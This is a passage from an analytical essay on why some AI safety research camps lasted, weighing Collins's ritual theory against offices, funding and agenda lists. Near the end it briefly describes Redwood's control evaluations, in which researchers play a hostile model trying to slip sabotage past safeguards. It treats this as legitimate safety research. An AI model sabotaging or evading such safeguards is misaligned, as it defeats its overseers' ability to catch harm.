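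This fits poorly with Collins's theory. Ritual should matter most in a camp whose claims are hard to check, and this camp's claims are among the hardest to check in AI safety. Collins could reply that a few mathematicians thinking quietly at their desks in the same office may have had little shared focus, but nobody recorded how often they argued at a whiteboard, so this is untested. MIRI's turn to governance is enough to explain why the team ended, though not why it drifted earlier, and Demski's explanation of the drift works without a theory of emotion.

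Shard theory faded less completely. Its supporters hold that training gives an AI system many separate motivations, or shards, each active in certain situations, and that human values work in a similar way. According to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, the team started in spring 2022 with about four to six people. Groups worked on the theory at the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, which closed in March 2023. The 2024 list had the heading "(Descendents of) shard theory", and its reviewers described the work as by then more of an empirical programme in machine learning. The 2025 list had no heading for it.

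The researchers kept working, although the timing fits the view that the office's closure was to blame. The 2025 list includes Turner among Google DeepMind's safety researchers. He and Alex Cloud, whom the 2024 list had named under shard theory, are both listed under inoculation prompting, a method in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not learn to misbehave in general. Activation engineering, which means changing a model's internal signals to steer what it does, was closely linked to shard theory in 2023 and had 15 papers and posts in the 2025 list.

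Of the four measures of cohesion, shard theory's shared vocabulary has clearly declined, while at least some members still work together. The most likely reason for the decline is that the experiments were useful to people who didn't care about the theory. Members' jobs at a large company may also have contributed, because their colleagues had no reason to adopt the word "shard".

### Camps that lasted without an office

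Vanessa Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and says what it would mean for one to be aligned with the other. Her agenda has its own heading in all three lists, with nearly the same description each time. The reviewers estimated that two people worked on it in 2023 and three in 2024. The 2025 list names Kosoy, a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, and Gergely Szücs, and includes six pieces of work. The group has had no shared office in Berkeley or London, and its funding is modest. Its vocabulary has also been stable, with "infra-Bayesian" still in the titles of several of its 2024 pieces.

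An agenda can last without an office. But Kosoy is both the founder and the main researcher of her agenda, so it would presumably continue for as long as she wanted to work on it and had funding. We want to know whether newcomers stay, and a camp of three is too small to show that. Kosoy has also had support from MATS, so some of the contact behind the work may have been in person.

Singular learning theory is a better test because the camp grew. Its supporters use algebraic geometry to look for sudden changes during training in which a model gains a new ability. Much of their early contact was at online seminars in a virtual world, where their game characters stood in front of shared whiteboards. A summit brought the group together in 2023, and the research group Timaeus followed later that year. The reviewers estimated that Timaeus had about ten people in 2023 and at least that many in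 2024. In 2025 the heading that covers its field had 14 papers and posts.

A virtual world is an unusually good remote medium by Collins's standards, because participants can see who else has come and can tell from the figures gathered at a whiteboard that others are attending to the same thing. Collins would still expect the seminars to create a weak bond and the summit to strengthen it, and the camp became an organisation only after people had met in person.

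His theory predicts that order of events, but so do other explanations. People who fly to a summit on algebraic geometry are already committed, so the summit may not have made them more so. The founders also needed to meet to settle practical questions, such as who would run the organisation and who would ask for grants. The research gave them results to show funders, and the sums announced for Timaeus rose from $145,000 in the first list to $700,050 in the second. The case supports the claim that a camp can form online and keep going with occasional meetings, but it cannot show whether this camp would have survived with none.

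EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to build large language models and give them away. For its interpretability work, the reviewers listed about 12 full-time people and about 50 part-time volunteers in 2023, and six people in 2024. Belrose is the only researcher named in both years. The collective has resembled a university department more than a circle of friends, in that it has kept going as people came and went.

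Anyone can join EleutherAI. In Collins's model, open membership produces weak solidarity, and members with little solidarity should leave easily, as EleutherAI's seem to have done. The collective has lasted anyway, probably because many people outside it use its software and models, and companies such as CoreWeave and Hugging Face have funded it. Because its work is public, it can easily replace volunteers who leave, whereas a camp that depended on trust among a dozen people could not survive such turnover.

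However, of the six camps, every one that had more than three members and kept them had also met in person. Kosoy's group is tiny, EleutherAI's people turned over, and the singular learning theorists held a summit. With so few cases this could easily be chance, but it is what people who believe retreats help camps last would expect.

### Who still appears together

Joint papers would be a better sign of cohesion than headings. Toobaee and colleagues mapped who writes with whom across AI, but their data stop in 2019, before most of these camps existed, and they didn't divide the field into camps. The yearly lists are a rough substitute, because the reviewers name a few people for each agenda. The table shows how many of the people named in 2023 appeared again under the same agenda, or its nearest successor, in 2024. The agendas include control evaluations, a method Redwood Research developed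 for getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to cause harm.

| Camp | Named in 2023 | Still named in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory (Timaeus) | 4 | 4 |
| Control evaluations (Redwood) | 3 | 3 |
| Shard theory | 2 | 2 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 1 | 1 |
| EleutherAI | 4 | 1 |
| Superalignment | 4 | 1 |

The only person still listed under Superalignment was Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic, so the true figure is arguably zero. The camps either kept everybody, as Redwood and Kosoy's did, or lost nearly everybody, as Superalignment and EleutherAI did. Redwood and Superalignment each shared an office every day, while the other two worked largely online. The reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and began from the previous year's list, so some names probably remained because nobody deleted them.

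Counting joint papers would also miss some of the influence researchers have on each other. In 2025 Demski and Sam Eisenstat, another researcher in agent foundations, each wrote a paper for ILIAD, the conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. Neither co-authored the other's paper, but Demski noticed that both build on an algebra of random variables. He decided that Eisenstat's version was better and wanted to rebuild his own work in it.

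### A conversation at Carnegie Mellon

Demski's account also includes the closest thing to emotional energy in the history of these camps. In spring 2025 he gave a talk at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, roughly the same one he had been giving for a year, and afterwards had an excited discussion with Garrabrant. Looking back, he thought the discussion hadn't been very different from their earlier ones, but this time the ideas felt concrete and usable.

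Over the following weeks, Demski's discussions with his usual colleagues also changed, and he felt that after years of exploring in different directions they had arrived in the same place. He spent part of the summer writing a paper based on the conversation. Garrabrant's earlier mathematical work, which he had admired from a distance, now seemed urgent to him. He also met Cole Wyeth at the conference, and they have stayed in touch.

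Demski went home with drive and a sense of common purpose, though the conversation had mostly repeated earlier ones. He had also misunderstood part of it, and Garrabrant later explained that he had meant something significantly different. The misunderstanding turned into a paper Demski still thinks worth pursuing. If meetings help by spreading information, this conversation should have done little, but its effect on Demski fits Collins's account of a successful ritual.

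The effect lasted for months, longer than the few days Collins allows for emotional energy, though discussions in the weeks after the conference could have renewed it. But Demski wrote some months later and warned that others might not share his impression. The ideas may also have been converging anyway. A reader replied that for the last few months they too had felt that the tools of agent foundations had something important in common, and did not credit a conference. One of ILIAD's organisers wrote that they started it because they already sensed more agreement among researchers than people assumed.

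The agent foundations camp no longer has an institution. The MATS page *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist at an organisation called AFFINE and gives his location during the programme as Grand Rapids, Michigan. In 2023, when MIRI still employed the team, the list had no separate heading for agent foundations. The 2025 list had one, with ten papers and posts. This is partly due to a new way of sorting, but the camp's research has evidently continued without its institution, and its members now meet at conferences.

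### Offices that open where a camp is already strong

The Redwood Research staff who work on control evaluations are the clearest example of a camp that shared an office and flourished. They play the part of a hostile model, trying to slip sabotage past a set of safeguards, and then estimate how often the safeguards would catch it. The reviewers estimated that about ten people worked on control in 2023 and nine in 2024, and the 2025 list has 22 papers and posts on it from across the field. All three people named for it in 2023 were still there a year later, and they also worked at Constellation.

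But Redwood already had money, staff and a reputation when it created Constellation, and the camp then did well there. Similarly, some of LISA's first tenants were already running when it opened. If organisers open offices where camps are strong, camps with offices will last longer even when the offices don't help them. To separate the effect of an office from a camp's existing strength, someone would have to look at how groups fared in offices that opened for other reasons, such as a donated building.

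The record of failures is also thin. Anyone who compiles a list by word of mouth will hear more about groups that host talks and parties. The 2023 compiler said he was probably a couple of months behind because he didn't go to parties. A camp of four friends who met weekly in a flat in 2021 and gave up after a year would have no heading in such a list, and neither would an online group that fell silent. We don't know which kind of failure is more common, so we can't say which way the missing cases would shift the comparison.

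Comparing agendas within Redwood avoids some of these problems, because many of the same people worked on several of them. By 2023 Redwood had abandoned an early project that fine-tuned models to avoid harmful output. It was also working on anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces a good result for an unusual and suspicious reason. A year later the reviewers listed that agenda under two researchers from outside Redwood's control team, Belrose and Erik Jenner. The researchers working on control stayed with it, and other organisations took it up.

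The staff, kitchen and weekly talks were much the same for all three agendas, so they cannot explain why only one spread. AI companies could use control on the models they already had, without first solving the harder problem of giving a model the right goals. One commenter on the 2024 list described the field's turn to control as giving up, and another replied that it widened the margin of safety while other work went on. Throughout, Redwood had a group of people willing to change their minds together, and daily contact may well have helped with that.
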